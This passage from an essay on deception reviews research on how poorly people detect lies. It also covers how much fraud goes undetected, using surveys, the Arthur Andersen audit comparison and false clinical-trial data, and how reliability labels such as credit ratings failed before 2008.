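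Bond and DePaulo point out that the difference in how people judge lies and truths is larger than most effects that social psychologists measure. But it is of little use to someone deciding whether to believe one person. Judges call 47% of lies false, but they also call 39% of truths false, so a verdict of "false" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A verdict of "true" has a ratio of 0.87, which is about as uninformative. By comparison, the car seller's refusal to allow an inspection in the earlier example had a ratio of 3.

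One reason may be that people look for a rare kind of liar. Bond and DePaulo think that people treat their own lies as minor and practical but other people's as serious wrongs, and so expect a liar to be ashamed, fidget and avoid their eyes. Most liars have no reason to feel so ashamed, because most lies are small. An honest person desperate to be believed may look much more like the liar people imagine.

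### When most statements are true

Judges in these experiments call more than half of the statements true, and this truth bias makes them more accurate about truths than about lies. Levine and his colleagues named this difference the veracity effect. Because of it, a judge's score depends on how many of the statements are true. In the model that Levine worked out with Hee Sun Park, the score is a weighted average:

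accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's figures, judges are right 54% of the time when half of the statements are true, 59.6% when nine in ten are true, and 47% when all are lies. Their ability to tell lies from truths is the same in all three cases. Somebody who believed everything would never catch a lie, but would still be right 90% of the time when nine in ten statements were true.

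Outside the laboratory, most statements are probably true. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 are lies, and a listener tells them from the truths as well as people do in experiments.

| | Listener believes it | Listener rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 549 | 351 | 900 |
| Lies | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Total | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

Of the 602 statements that the listener believes, 53 are lies, or 8.8%. If the listener had believed all 1,000, 10% would have been lies, so all this judging has filtered out very little. It has also cost a lot, because the listener has rejected 351 true statements to avoid 47 lies. (The calculation assumes that people recognise the same proportion of lies when lies are rare as when half of all statements are lies. If they became more trusting, they would reject fewer truths but also believe more of the lies.)

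If people had no other way to catch lies, it would be hard to maintain that vigilance defeats most deception.

### Better signs and better information

Perhaps judges do badly because they look for the wrong signs. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) tested whether people who know the right signs do better. They asked 246 people whether liars' statements show more or less of 17 features, such as coherence and detail. Earlier research had linked ten of these features to lying or telling the truth. On average, participants were right about only five or six of the 17. Liars correct themselves less often than honest people do, but most participants thought the opposite.

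Each participant then judged eight accounts of an unpleasant experience, such as an accident or a crime. Four were true and four invented. Participants who knew more about the signs found the true accounts slightly more credible, but the correlation was only 0.14, so this knowledge accounted for about 2% of the differences in their ratings. It made no difference to how credible they found the invented accounts. There was also no statistically significant link when they only had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive".

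Participants recognised 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average of 49%, which is no better than guessing. Their accuracy was about the same whether they saw a video, heard a recording or read a transcript. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that most of the valid signs are marks of a true account, and that false accounts vary too much to have marks of their own. A listener who knows the signs may therefore recognise a good true story without being any better at spotting a false one. But few of the participants knew many of the signs, so the study is little guide to how well someone who knew them thoroughly would do.

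People detect lies much better when they know something about the situation. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) describes eight experiments by other researchers in which judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also had relevant background information were right 75%.

In another experiment, some judges only watched the speakers and were right about who was lying 51% of the time. Others also learned whether each speaker had an incentive to lie, and were right 76% of the time. Judges who learned about the incentives but did not see the speakers were right 97% of the time. Watching the speakers apparently distracted people from much better evidence. Incentives are probably a weaker guide in ordinary life, where many people who would gain by lying tell the truth anyway.

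These results support the view that people are vigilant, since Sperber and colleagues expect hearers to compare a claim with what they already know rather than rely on the liar's behaviour. When strangers talk about their private lives in an experiment, hearers know almost nothing to compare the claims with, so the 54% figure probably understates how well people detect lies about familiar subjects. It may still be about right for a source whose claims the hearer cannot check.

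### How people say they found out

In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they had found out. *In their own words*, a 2023 study of fraud victims by Junger, Koning and colleagues, summarises the students' answers. The students had caught only 14.9% of the lies at the time. They took more than a day to discover 60.3% of them, and more than a week for 39.7%. They learned of the lie from someone else in 32% of cases and from physical evidence in 18%, and the liar confessed unprompted in 8%. Many of the other discoveries involved a combination of these.

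Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, repeated the study but thought the original question missed what first made people suspicious. People who explain how they *discovered* a lie will naturally mention the proof, even if something in the liar's behaviour first made them look for it. Suppose a friend who is usually relaxed blushes as he explains why he missed your party. The blush proves nothing, but it may lead you to ask somebody else where he was that night.

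They therefore asked some students about a lie they had discovered and others about a lie they had suspected. In their first study, students mentioned the liar's behaviour for no more than about 5% of the discovered lies, but for at least 43% of the suspected ones. In the second, behaviour made up 14% of the clues to discovered lies and 38% of those to suspected ones.

Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, went back to the published figures and disproved the researchers' further claim that behaviour was the more common reason for suspicion. Even among the clues that made students suspicious in the second study, 62% were things like physical evidence or a conflict with what the students already knew. But Masip and Sánchez agree that behaviour matters more in raising a suspicion than in confirming it.

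This fits truth-default theory, in which a shifty manner is one of the triggers for suspicion. It doesn't show that a shifty manner is a good reason for suspicion, because the students described only occasions when they believed somebody had lied to them. Nobody recorded how often people behaved the same way while telling the truth. If such behaviour is as weak a sign of lying as it seems in the laboratory, many of the searches it prompts will be about honest people.

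Masip and Sánchez also combined the available studies of discovered lies. Participants mentioned the liar's behaviour for about 16% of the lies and other information for over 80%. The exact figures are uncertain because the studies disagree. Behaviour played a part in 11% of the lies that Park's students recalled, but in about a third of those that a small group of police officers recalled. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) describes a later study, which did not find that other information predominated.

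### The lies nobody can recall

All these studies are seriously limited because people can describe only the lies they have discovered. The 14.9% in Park's study is a share of discovered lies, so the share of *all* lies that people catch at once must be lower. The students' answers don't show how much lower. It would be about 7.5% if people eventually discover half of the lies they hear, and about 1.5% if they discover one in ten.

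The reported delays are misleading for the same reason. A student who will learn of a lie in five years cannot report it now, so surveys miss the slowest discoveries as well as the lies that never come out. Surveys also exaggerate how often third parties and physical evidence expose lies, because they include only lies that left something to find. A lie about where someone spent Saturday night, which a dozen people may be able to contradict, is more likely to be counted than a lie about feelings, which has no witnesses.

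To get closer to everyday life, Sánchez and colleagues had 29 students report every lie they noticed over ten weeks. The students noticed only 67 in total, about one each every four weeks. They were confident that nearly all of these were lies, though the researchers could not check. They noticed 43% within ten minutes, a much larger share than Park's students had. This may be because they reported lies as they noticed them instead of choosing one from memory, but there were too few lies to be sure.

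In 61% of cases, the student suspected nothing until a clue exposed the lie, as when a boyfriend sees a photograph of his girlfriend dancing on a night when she was supposedly studying. Of the clues that exposed these lies, 83% were something other than the liar's behaviour.

Other research suggests that people tell one or two lies a day on average. If the students heard lies at that rate, each heard between 70 and 140 in ten weeks and noticed two or three. The comparison is very rough. The students reported only lies told to them face to face, and probably did not report every polite fib. Levine also warns that the daily average is misleading, because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies and many students may not have met one. Still, the researchers are probably right that many lies went unnoticed, since the students knew they were in a study of lying and might have been more alert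 than usual.

The diary supports the view that people cannot tell they are being fooled, at least while they still believe the lie. Parents, siblings, partners and friends, whom one would normally trust, told about half of the 67 lies. Most of the discoveries depended more on luck than on watchfulness.

### Frauds people recognise and frauds they don't

Lies between friends are often trivial, so people may not try very hard to catch them. People have more reason to be careful about fraud. In early 2021, Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people from a random sample of Dutch households. During the previous year, 41.7% had been the target of at least one fraud attempt, and 15.7% had become victims. The share of people who fell for an attempt varied greatly by type of fraud.

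| Type of fraud | Met an attempt | Became a victim | Victims as a share of those who met one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or other organisation | 14.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Phishing for passwords or bank details | 18.8% | 1.3% | 7% |
| Posing as a friend or relative in need | 12.9% | 1.6% | 12% |
| Investment fraud | 8.5% | 1.4% | 16% |
| Selling goods that never arrive or are a scam | 17.3% | 10.5% | 61% |

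The last column is only a rough guide to how often each fraud succeeds. Someone who gets fifty phishing emails in a year counts only once, so the share of phishing emails that work must be far below 7%. A shopper who leaves a fraudulent web shop without buying anything will never know there was an attempt, so 61% is probably too high for purchases. But the difference is large, probably because banks don't ask for passwords by email, while honest shops ask for payment in advance just as fraudulent ones do.

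The researchers also asked people who had escaped a fraud why they had not lost money. Of the 934 who gave a usable answer, 69% had recognised it from what they knew about fraud. They knew, for instance, that banks never ask for details by text message, or had seen the trick in the news. Another 28% had noticed a mistake, such as a bill for something they had never ordered, and 26% had a feeling that something was wrong. (People could give more than one reason.) Very few had checked. 5.5% had contacted somebody else about it, 4% had looked for information themselves, and two people had called the police.

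When the fraudster posed as a friend or relative, nearly half of those who escaped relied on what they knew about that person. One wrote that "my daughter would never ask for money via an app". This is the kind of effortless check that Sperber and colleagues describe. It works well here because the fraudster knows much less about the daughter than her parent does. A daughter trying to deceive her own parent would not lack that knowledge.

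Of 393 victims who described the most important fraud against them, 77.9% could not point to any warning sign, even in hindsight. The other 22% had noticed something at the time or recognised a sign later. Some of the first group may have forgotten a warning or been embarrassed to mention it. But hindsight usually makes warnings easier to see, so the figure is good evidence that many frauds give their victims no sign that they would recognise.

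Junger and colleagues conclude that knowledge of fraud is the best protection against it. They counted noticing mistakes and following personal safety rules as knowledge. Among people who had escaped an attempt through such knowledge, 15.3% became a victim of some fraud that year, compared with 35.6% of those who had escaped without it.

People who had relied on distrust became victims more often than those who had not (26.5% against 16.7%), and the figures for checking were almost the same. This does not show that distrust or checking is harmful. The researchers recoded people who mentioned knowledge as not having used the other methods, so those who relied on distrust or checking were compared mainly with people who had recognised the fraud. People may also check most often when a fraud is convincing enough to leave them in doubt.

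Knowledge also has limits, because recognising one fraud did not make people safe from others. Among those who had recognised a fraud by knowledge, the share who fell for one that year was almost the same as the 15.7% among everybody surveyed, though they may have met more attempts than other people. The fraud that caught someone was not necessarily like the one they had escaped. Junger and colleagues doubt that there are signs common to all frauds, and suggest that people may need to learn about each method separately.

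So the survey gives good support to the view that people are vigilant against strangers and well-known tricks. Most people who met a phishing attempt did not fall for it, and they often saw through it at once. The survey gives less support to the idea that this vigilance protects them from a source they already trust. For trusted sources, the experience of the 77.9% is probably a better guide.

Those victims had no warning, but they did find out. Someone who buys a camera from a fraudulent shop learns the truth when no camera arrives, even if they never felt suspicious. But if an adviser invents the profits on a client's savings and sends reassuring statements every quarter, the client may not discover the fraud until they try to withdraw the money.

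## How much deception is never found

No regulator or survey will count a dishonest adviser's client as a victim until the client tries to withdraw money. Every total of known frauds leaves such people out, just as the students' accounts left out the lies they had never discovered. If investigators know of 100 cases of a fraud, there may have been 200 in all or 2,000, and studying the 100 more closely won't show which.

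The number of fraud complaints can also change when the amount of fraud does not. *The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) reports that complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission rose from 137,000 in 2001 to over a million in 2012. Yet in the commission's surveys of the public about the same types of fraud, the share of people who had been victims in the past year fell from 10.7% in 2005 to 9.2% in 2011. Deevy and Beals suggest that the internet had made it easier to complain.

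Surveys reach the many victims who never complained. In the surveys that Deevy and Beals compare, only 8% to 29% of people who told an interviewer about a fraud had also reported it to the police or a consumer agency. People reported losing $10 billion to fraud in 2023, but AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, cites the commission's estimate that the true figure could be as high as $158.3 billion. An adjustment like this allows for victims who kept quiet but does little to count those who don't know they were cheated. To count them, researchers need a way of finding cases that doesn't depend on the victim discovering the fraud.

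### Asking what happened without calling it fraud

One way to include unnoticed fraud in an estimate is to describe frauds to people without calling them frauds. In late 2020, AARP asked a large sample of American adults about 26 common scams, which the interviewers described only as "scenarios that are seen in the marketplace". AARP counted anyone who had spent money in one of these scenarios as a victim. It estimated that one adult in six, or 33 million people, had lost money to a scam in the past year.

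In spring 2022, AARP went back to 890 people who had described paying into such schemes, and 81% of them said they had not lost money to a scam during the period in question. AARP concluded that 20 million Americans may be victims without knowing it.

AARP's researchers are right to say "may", because they think some of these people had forgotten the episode or were too embarrassed to admit it. About a year and a half passed between the two surveys, which is a long time to remember a small loss. Deevy and Beals describe earlier studies in which researchers interviewed crime victims whose names they had taken from police files. The victims remembered best when the crime had happened within the previous three months.

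Some of the 81% may also have been right. The most common scams in the follow-up included fake charities and "notarios", who pretend to be qualified to give immigrants legal help. Someone who had given money to a real charity over the phone might have thought the description of a charity scam matched their experience. AARP would then have counted a genuine donation as a fraud.

The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that regulates American brokers, found a similar gap within a single survey. In autumn 2012 it asked 2,364 Americans aged 40 or over about types of financial offer that are often fraudulent. It found that 11% had lost a significant amount of money after accepting such an offer, but when asked directly, only 4% said they had been victims of fraud. If the 4% were all among the 11%, nearly two thirds of those who lost money did not call it fraud.

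Forgetting can't explain this gap, because people described the loss and denied the fraud in the same survey. Embarrassment could explain some of it. So could honest losses, since the offers included penny stocks and oil and gas ventures, which can lose money without anyone lying.

ThinkAdvisor, a publication for financial advisers, reports that at least 16% of people in this survey had put money into one of the offers, so about 5% had invested without reporting a large loss. Many of them had probably risked very little or got out in time. But some may have owned an investment that did not exist, and they would have given the same answers as people whose investments were sound.

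People also differ in what they are willing to call fraud. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, asked 3,000 adults the same questions about fraud under different survey titles. When the survey was called "Fraud in the United States", 28% reported a fraud in the past year. When it was called "Crime and Fraud in the United States" and began with questions about robbery and assault, 24% did. The difference was much larger among people who placed themselves high in society (39% against 23%).

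A survey's title does not make people less aware of a fraud. Beals thinks that people who had just answered questions about burglary and assault may have counted only the most serious frauds. She also warns that the higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. Similarly, in the FTC's first survey in 2003, many people who described a specific fraud said they had not experienced consumer fraud.

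### Victims whose names investigators already had

Surveying confirmed victims removes the doubt about whether a fraud occurred. In 2010, interviewers working for AARP telephoned 723 confirmed victims, whose names came from law enforcement lists, according to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study*. Only 37% of those over 55 acknowledged that someone had defrauded them, compared with 56% of younger victims.

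Many of these people had presumably gone to the police themselves or heard from an investigator, so their denials more likely came from embarrassment than from ignorance.

In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) identified fraud victims without relying on them to come forward. US postal inspectors had intercepted envelopes on their way to fraudsters and later returned the payments. The researchers wrote to the 4,081 usable addresses on these envelopes and asked about five types of fraud. Of 823 respondents aged 60 or over, 36% reported no fraud in the past year, although somebody at their address had recently posted money to a fraudster.

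That person may not have been the one who filled in the survey. The inspectors did not supply names, so the researchers addressed their letters to "Postal Customer". The inspectors had also identified some of the addresses as early as 2021, but the 2023 survey asked only about the previous twelve months. Both problems make 36% too high as an estimate of how many victims were unaware. On the other hand, only 23% of households replied, and people who saw nothing wrong with the offers they had answered may have been less interested in a survey about scams.

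All these surveys start from schemes that somebody has already exposed. AARP could list 26 scams only because investigators knew about them, and a new kind of fraud would not be on the list. Before 2005, for example, outsiders did not understand that companies were backdating share options. A company would pick a past date when its share price had been low and pretend to have granted the options then, which made them more valuable. Bebchuk and colleagues later found that, between 1996 and 2005, a chief executive or director at 12% of listed companies had received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. Some of them may have been lucky, but nobody designing a survey in 2000 would have known to ask about backdating.

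### When Arthur Andersen's clients lost their auditor

Three financial economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. Late that year, the accounts of one client, the energy company Enron, turned out to be false. Suspicion then fell on all of Andersen's clients. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists looked for another Enron, as did short-sellers, who make money when a share price falls.

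Companies with other auditors faced less scrutiny, so the economists compared how often old frauds came to light in the two groups. In either group,

share of companies exposed = share committing fraud × chance that a fraud is exposed

The economists divided the share exposed among other companies by the share exposed among Andersen's former clients. They then made two assumptions. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups before the collapse, so that the shares committing fraud cancel out. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, which makes their chance of exposure 1. This leaves

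share exposed (others) ÷ share exposed (Andersen) = chance of exposure under ordinary scrutiny

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frauds come to light at 90 of 1,000 former Andersen clients, which received extra scrutiny, and at 30 of 1,000 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny found all of it, the other companies also had 90 frauds, of which 60 stayed hidden, so ordinary scrutiny exposed one in three. If the extra scrutiny found only three quarters of the frauds, each group had 120, and ordinary scrutiny exposed one in four. The method therefore underestimates hidden fraud if the extra scrutiny misses some frauds.

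The real study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. The economists counted misconduct that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and measured it in four ways.

| Type of misconduct | Cases exposed | Share normally exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
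| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

The economists trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but much less likely to discover price fixing, for instance. Combining these two rows gives a detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which would mean that about two out of three frauds stay hidden.

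They then used the detection rate to estimate how common fraud was. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies a year were committing securities fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Using the 47% rate from the lawsuits gives about 7%. Corrected accounts were far more common, and the same method implies that 41% of large companies misreported something in a given year. The economists do not claim that all of these errors were serious.

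The assumption that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies needs the most defence, because Andersen may have missed Enron's fraud by being a lax auditor in general. If its clients had committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other companies, the true detection rate would be about 50% instead of 33%.

The economists found that Andersen's clients were no more likely than others to have a known fraud between 1998 and 2000. That is weak evidence, because a lax auditor might have more fraud among its clients and find less of it. But Andersen's clients also scored no worse than other companies on two measures that use published figures to estimate the likelihood of manipulation, whether or not anyone has caught it. Some evidence suggests that Andersen's Houston office, which was near Enron, tolerated more flattering accounts than its rivals did, but the economists found no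 difference when they looked only at large companies in Texas.

The economists checked 2004 to 2006 and found that frauds emerged at similar rates in both groups. If the extra scrutiny had only exposed frauds sooner, more should have emerged at the other companies in those years.

False alarms are harder to rule out. The companies in the lawsuits settled out of court, so the frauds are only alleged, and nobody proved intent. A nervous new auditor might also correct accounts that another auditor would reasonably have let pass. Each false alarm counted as fraud makes ordinary scrutiny look less effective than it was.

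Other methods give broadly similar estimates, mostly between 10% and 18% of companies, depending on what counts as fraud. Zakolyukina's 2018 model of accounting manipulation is an exception, implying that 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and that only 6% of manipulation came to light. The evidence that a large share of corporate fraud stayed hidden is therefore fairly strong, though the exact share is uncertain. The detection rate from the Andersen comparison is also based on frauds that began before a 2002 law tightened the rules on company accounts, so it may have changed since.

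### The same kind of paper with the raw data

Another way to estimate how much deception goes unnoticed is to get better data on cases others have already judged. Authors who submit a medical trial to a journal usually provide averages and other summary figures, not the results for each patient. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he also obtained a spreadsheet with a row for every patient. He found false data in 67 of these (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%).

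Carlisle did not choose at random which trials to request spreadsheets for, so the two groups also differed in other ways. At first he asked for a spreadsheet only when he was suspicious, for instance because an author had submitted false data before or had copied text from another paper. He requested spreadsheets for 16 of the first 314 trials. In 2019 the journal began routinely asking for spreadsheets for trials from the countries that sent it the most papers, including China, Egypt, India and Japan.

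Suspicion about particular trials does not explain the 44%, since about 43% of the 137 spreadsheets Carlisle obtained after the change also contained false data. But false data may be more common in some of those countries than elsewhere, so it is fairer to compare all the trials the journal received. The share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% after it. Authors are unlikely to have become that much more careless or dishonest within a few months, so most of the increase probably came from having better data to check.

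The suspicious-looking trials that Carlisle examined early on were only slightly more likely to contain false data than those he examined later. Half of the 16 did, compared with 43% of the later ones. Sixteen is a small number, but his other results also suggest that a trial's summary figures are a poor guide to whether its data are false. He used a statistical test that can show whether treatment groups are implausibly alike or different in average age, height and similar figures. In 84% of the trials with false data, the result was not unusual enough to raise suspicion.

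In one case, a journal editor had edited a paper through five revisions before the journal published it. When he later obtained the spreadsheet and sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found many copied blocks. In another case, he had the spreadsheet from the start but noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the fourth revision. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

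Carlisle also counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, though these may be honest mistakes rather than deception. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be minor errors. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to destroy his trust in it, whether the cause was lying or incompetence. By this standard, 26% of the trials with spreadsheets were zombies. He admits that these were his own opinions and that he may have been biased against some countries. He also knows that he missed some false data, because he sometimes found it only on a second or third look. Someone who invented patients more carefully might pass every test he used.

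*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 of the later trials to see whether anything in the papers could have identified the bad ones. The journal's investigations had found 35 that would have deserved retraction. These had slightly fewer authors on average, and each took place at a single hospital or other centre, but Bramley and colleagues could not otherwise reliably tell them apart from the rest. Nearly all the trials in both groups were in a public registry.

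All 35 bad trials came from the 138 with patient-level data, but the 71 without it may also include some. If bad trials were as common among the 71, about 18 more would have gone undetected. The true number may well be lower, since the 71 mostly came from other countries.

In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2021) used Carlisle's findings to make a much larger claim about published research. Carlisle thinks that other journals receive similar papers, which is plausible but untested. But he examined *submitted* papers, many of which journals reject. When he wrote, he knew of 24 trials with false data that had since been published, 15 of them zombies. Some bad trials clearly get published, but his study is too small and selective to show how many there are in medicine as a whole.

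### Confidence and a guaranteed 25%

People who have never discovered that someone fooled them may conclude that they are good at spotting fraud. *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,004 American adults in September 2025 and found that 71% were confident they could identify a fraud before it cost them money. Only 42% of those who said they had lost money to fraud in the past year were confident, compared with 76% of everybody else. But the second group includes any victims who had not yet found out, and they had no reason to feel less confident than people who had never met a fraudster.

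The survey had first asked whether people would accept an investment that promised "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return every year for the next 5 years". No honest investment can promise this. Yet 63% said they would invest, 21% definitely and 42% probably. At least a third of the sample must therefore have been both confident and willing to invest. Existing investors did worse than non-investors, with 72% willing to invest compared with 52%.

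This was a single hypothetical question, and it probably exaggerates how many people would hand over their money. Some may have accepted the guarantee as true because the question stated it. Respondents didn't have to choose a seller or find the money, and they had no chance to ask a friend or look the company up. In the same survey, 14% said that they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year. That figure omits undetected losses, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two results. The answers to the hypothetical question are better evidence that people do not recognise an impossible promise than that they would act on one.

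### From the average company to a particular one

An estimate of how common fraud is, including undetected fraud, is a much better starting point than a count of scandals. Some of the earlier examples used an invented 5% chance of deception. For large American companies around 2000, an investor could instead start from about 10%, then ask how much the absence of a scandal lowers that figure.

By the economists' figures, about 103 of every 1,000 such companies were committing fraud in an average year, and 34 of these were eventually exposed. Of the 966 companies that were not exposed, the other 69, or about 7%, were also committing fraud. The absence of a scandal therefore lowers the chance of fraud only from about 10% to 7%. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

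The figures vary with the group studied. The economists estimated that ordinary scrutiny exposes only 29% of securities frauds at smaller listed companies, compared with 47% at large ones. Carlisle found false data in 9 of the 10 Egyptian trials for which he had spreadsheets, but in only 2 of 11 from Japan. An editor with a new trial from Egypt has good reason to ask for the patient data, but ten trials are weak evidence about Egyptian research in general, and weaker evidence about the new trial's authors. None of these studies gives a figure for private accountants, friends or informers, and there is no good reason to apply the 10% to them.

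Even a perfect estimate for the right group would not identify the dishonest members. Of the 966 companies without a scandal, 897 were honest and 69 were not, so the 7% is only an average. An investor who wants a better estimate for one company needs to find something that differs between honest and dishonest companies. The auditor's signature does not help, because auditors had signed the accounts of both.

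## How trust in a source labelled reliable goes wrong

A reliability label is a public sign that a source can be trusted, such as an auditor's signature, a medical degree, a credit rating, a safety certificate or publication in a respected journal. People rely on labels because they cannot check most sources themselves. But whoever awards a label has usually checked something narrower than whether the source tells the truth. A doctor with a degree passed certain exams, perhaps thirty years ago. A company with a clean audit opinion showed its books to an accountant, who found no serious error. An editor and a few referees approved a paper in a medical journal, probably without ever seeing the patients' records. Anyone who relies on the label is also assuming that a source that passed the check will be right about the matter in hand.

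### Judging experts without being one

People can go by more than labels. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

- **Arguments.** The novice can listen to the experts debate, but many of their premises will be *esoteric*, meaning that only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater knowledge. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because a coached witness can give them too.
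- **Agreement.** The novice can count how many other experts take each side, though this helps only if they did not simply copy one another.
- **Credentials.** Degrees, licences and ratings record what other experts think of this one. Examiners pass students who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental, so a credential is worth little if the whole field is mistaken.
- **Interests.** The novice can ask who gains. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of those that nonprofit organisations had paid for, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. This does not show that the companies' researchers lied. The companies may have paid only for studies of their most promising drugs, or held back results they disliked.
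- **Track record.** The novice can find out how often each expert has been right before.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of these. He argues that novices can use one even if they cannot judge an expert's answers when they are given, because a statement can be hard to check at one time and easy to check later. Few people can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, a driver who cannot mend a car can tell that it now starts. Such problems often have thousands of possible answers, so someone who keeps getting them right is probably not guessing.

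The label "reliable" can be well founded. If people have seen for themselves that certain experts succeed, they have some reason to trust those whom these experts train or recommend.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find an expert's track record, and that a juror, for example, cannot research the expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, and questions whether novices can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgment. A good record is also less reassuring when the expert may be dishonest. It shows that someone can find the right answer, but a deceiver may have that ability and choose not to use it on the one question that matters.

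### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, outsiders cannot recognise a good result. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders cannot test who is expert in it and cannot test any field that depends on its results. Particle physics is not an island because, although hardly anyone can judge a particle physicist's work, nuclear engineers rely on it, and everybody can see that reactors run and bombs explode. Nguyen thinks morality and art are the fields most likely to be islands.

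A licence is much weaker evidence of expertise on an island such as moral judgment. Nguyen can barely understand aeronautical engineers, but he knows that aeroplanes seldom crash, which gives him reason to trust the profession and therefore the licences it awards. Moral judgment has no such public success to support a licence. People with different moral views would choose different experts, so they could not agree on who should award the licences either.

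The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral advice is useless, since only a moral expert could recognise another one, and an expert would not need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are somewhere between complete novices and perfect experts. A student who keeps finding, on reflection, that an adviser's arguments seem better than their own can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more. But this works only if the student's judgment is already fairly sound. People with bad judgment will be impressed by bad advisers, who will make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can form without a manipulator like the radio host in his other work, and the people in it need not be lazy or closed-minded.

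Few fields are perfect islands, but some may come close for a time. Nguyen mentions the philosopher Elijah Millgram's suggestion that high finance came close before the mortgage crash of 2007 and 2008, because outsiders found it hard to check. Many investors therefore relied on a label.

### An old record and a new standard

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a debt is to be repaid, and the highest rating is AAA. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, reported the findings of a US Senate investigation into the agencies. Investments rated AAA had historically had an expected loss of less than 0.05%. Yet by 2010 the agencies had downgraded to "junk" 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 that were backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, and 91% of those issued in 2007. The agencies had therefore withdrawn their highest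 rating from about nine in ten of these securities, though a downgrade does not itself mean that a security failed to pay.

AAA ratings had earlier built their good record largely on other kinds of debt. Traditional American mortgages, with interest rates fixed for thirty years, had default rates of 1% to 2%. The rating agencies had little data on the riskier loans that spread in the early 2000s, and assumptions they made instead turned out to be wrong. A source is reliable only for certain kinds of question, and the agencies were now answering a different kind under the same label.

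Moody's had also changed its standard. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody’s*, the company admitted in 2017 that from 2004 it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some Aaa securities built out of other debts. It extended this practice to all Aaa securities of that type in 2005, and to all Aaa "structured" securities, including those backed by mortgages, in 2006. Many of the banks that put the securities together knew about the change, but Moody's never announced it to the general market. An investor who looked up how Aaa securities had performed in the past was therefore seeing results from a stricter standard.

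Labels can also stay in place after the certifier has improved its method. In July 2006 Standard & Poor's, the other agency Levin's committee examined, adopted a new model that predicted far more defaults on high-risk mortgages. The agency used the model to rate new securities but did not retest those it had already rated. An older security bought that autumn therefore carried a rating that the new model might not have supported.

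### Certifiers who depend on those they certify

The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Levin compared this to one side in a court case paying the judge's salary. Good ratings were valuable to the banks, partly because the law barred some pension funds from buying anything below investment grade. Between 2002 and 2007, the combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion to over $6 billion.

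The investigators found emails that suggest the money mattered. An analyst at Standard & Poor's complained that a new model could have come out months earlier if the staff had not had to "massage" the figures for subprime and somewhat safer loans to "preserve market share". A banker at Merrill Lynch accepted a fee on the understanding that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's answered that its analysis did not depend on its fees, but later admitted that it had left its managing directors to resolve the "dilemma" between maintaining the quality of ratings and winning business.

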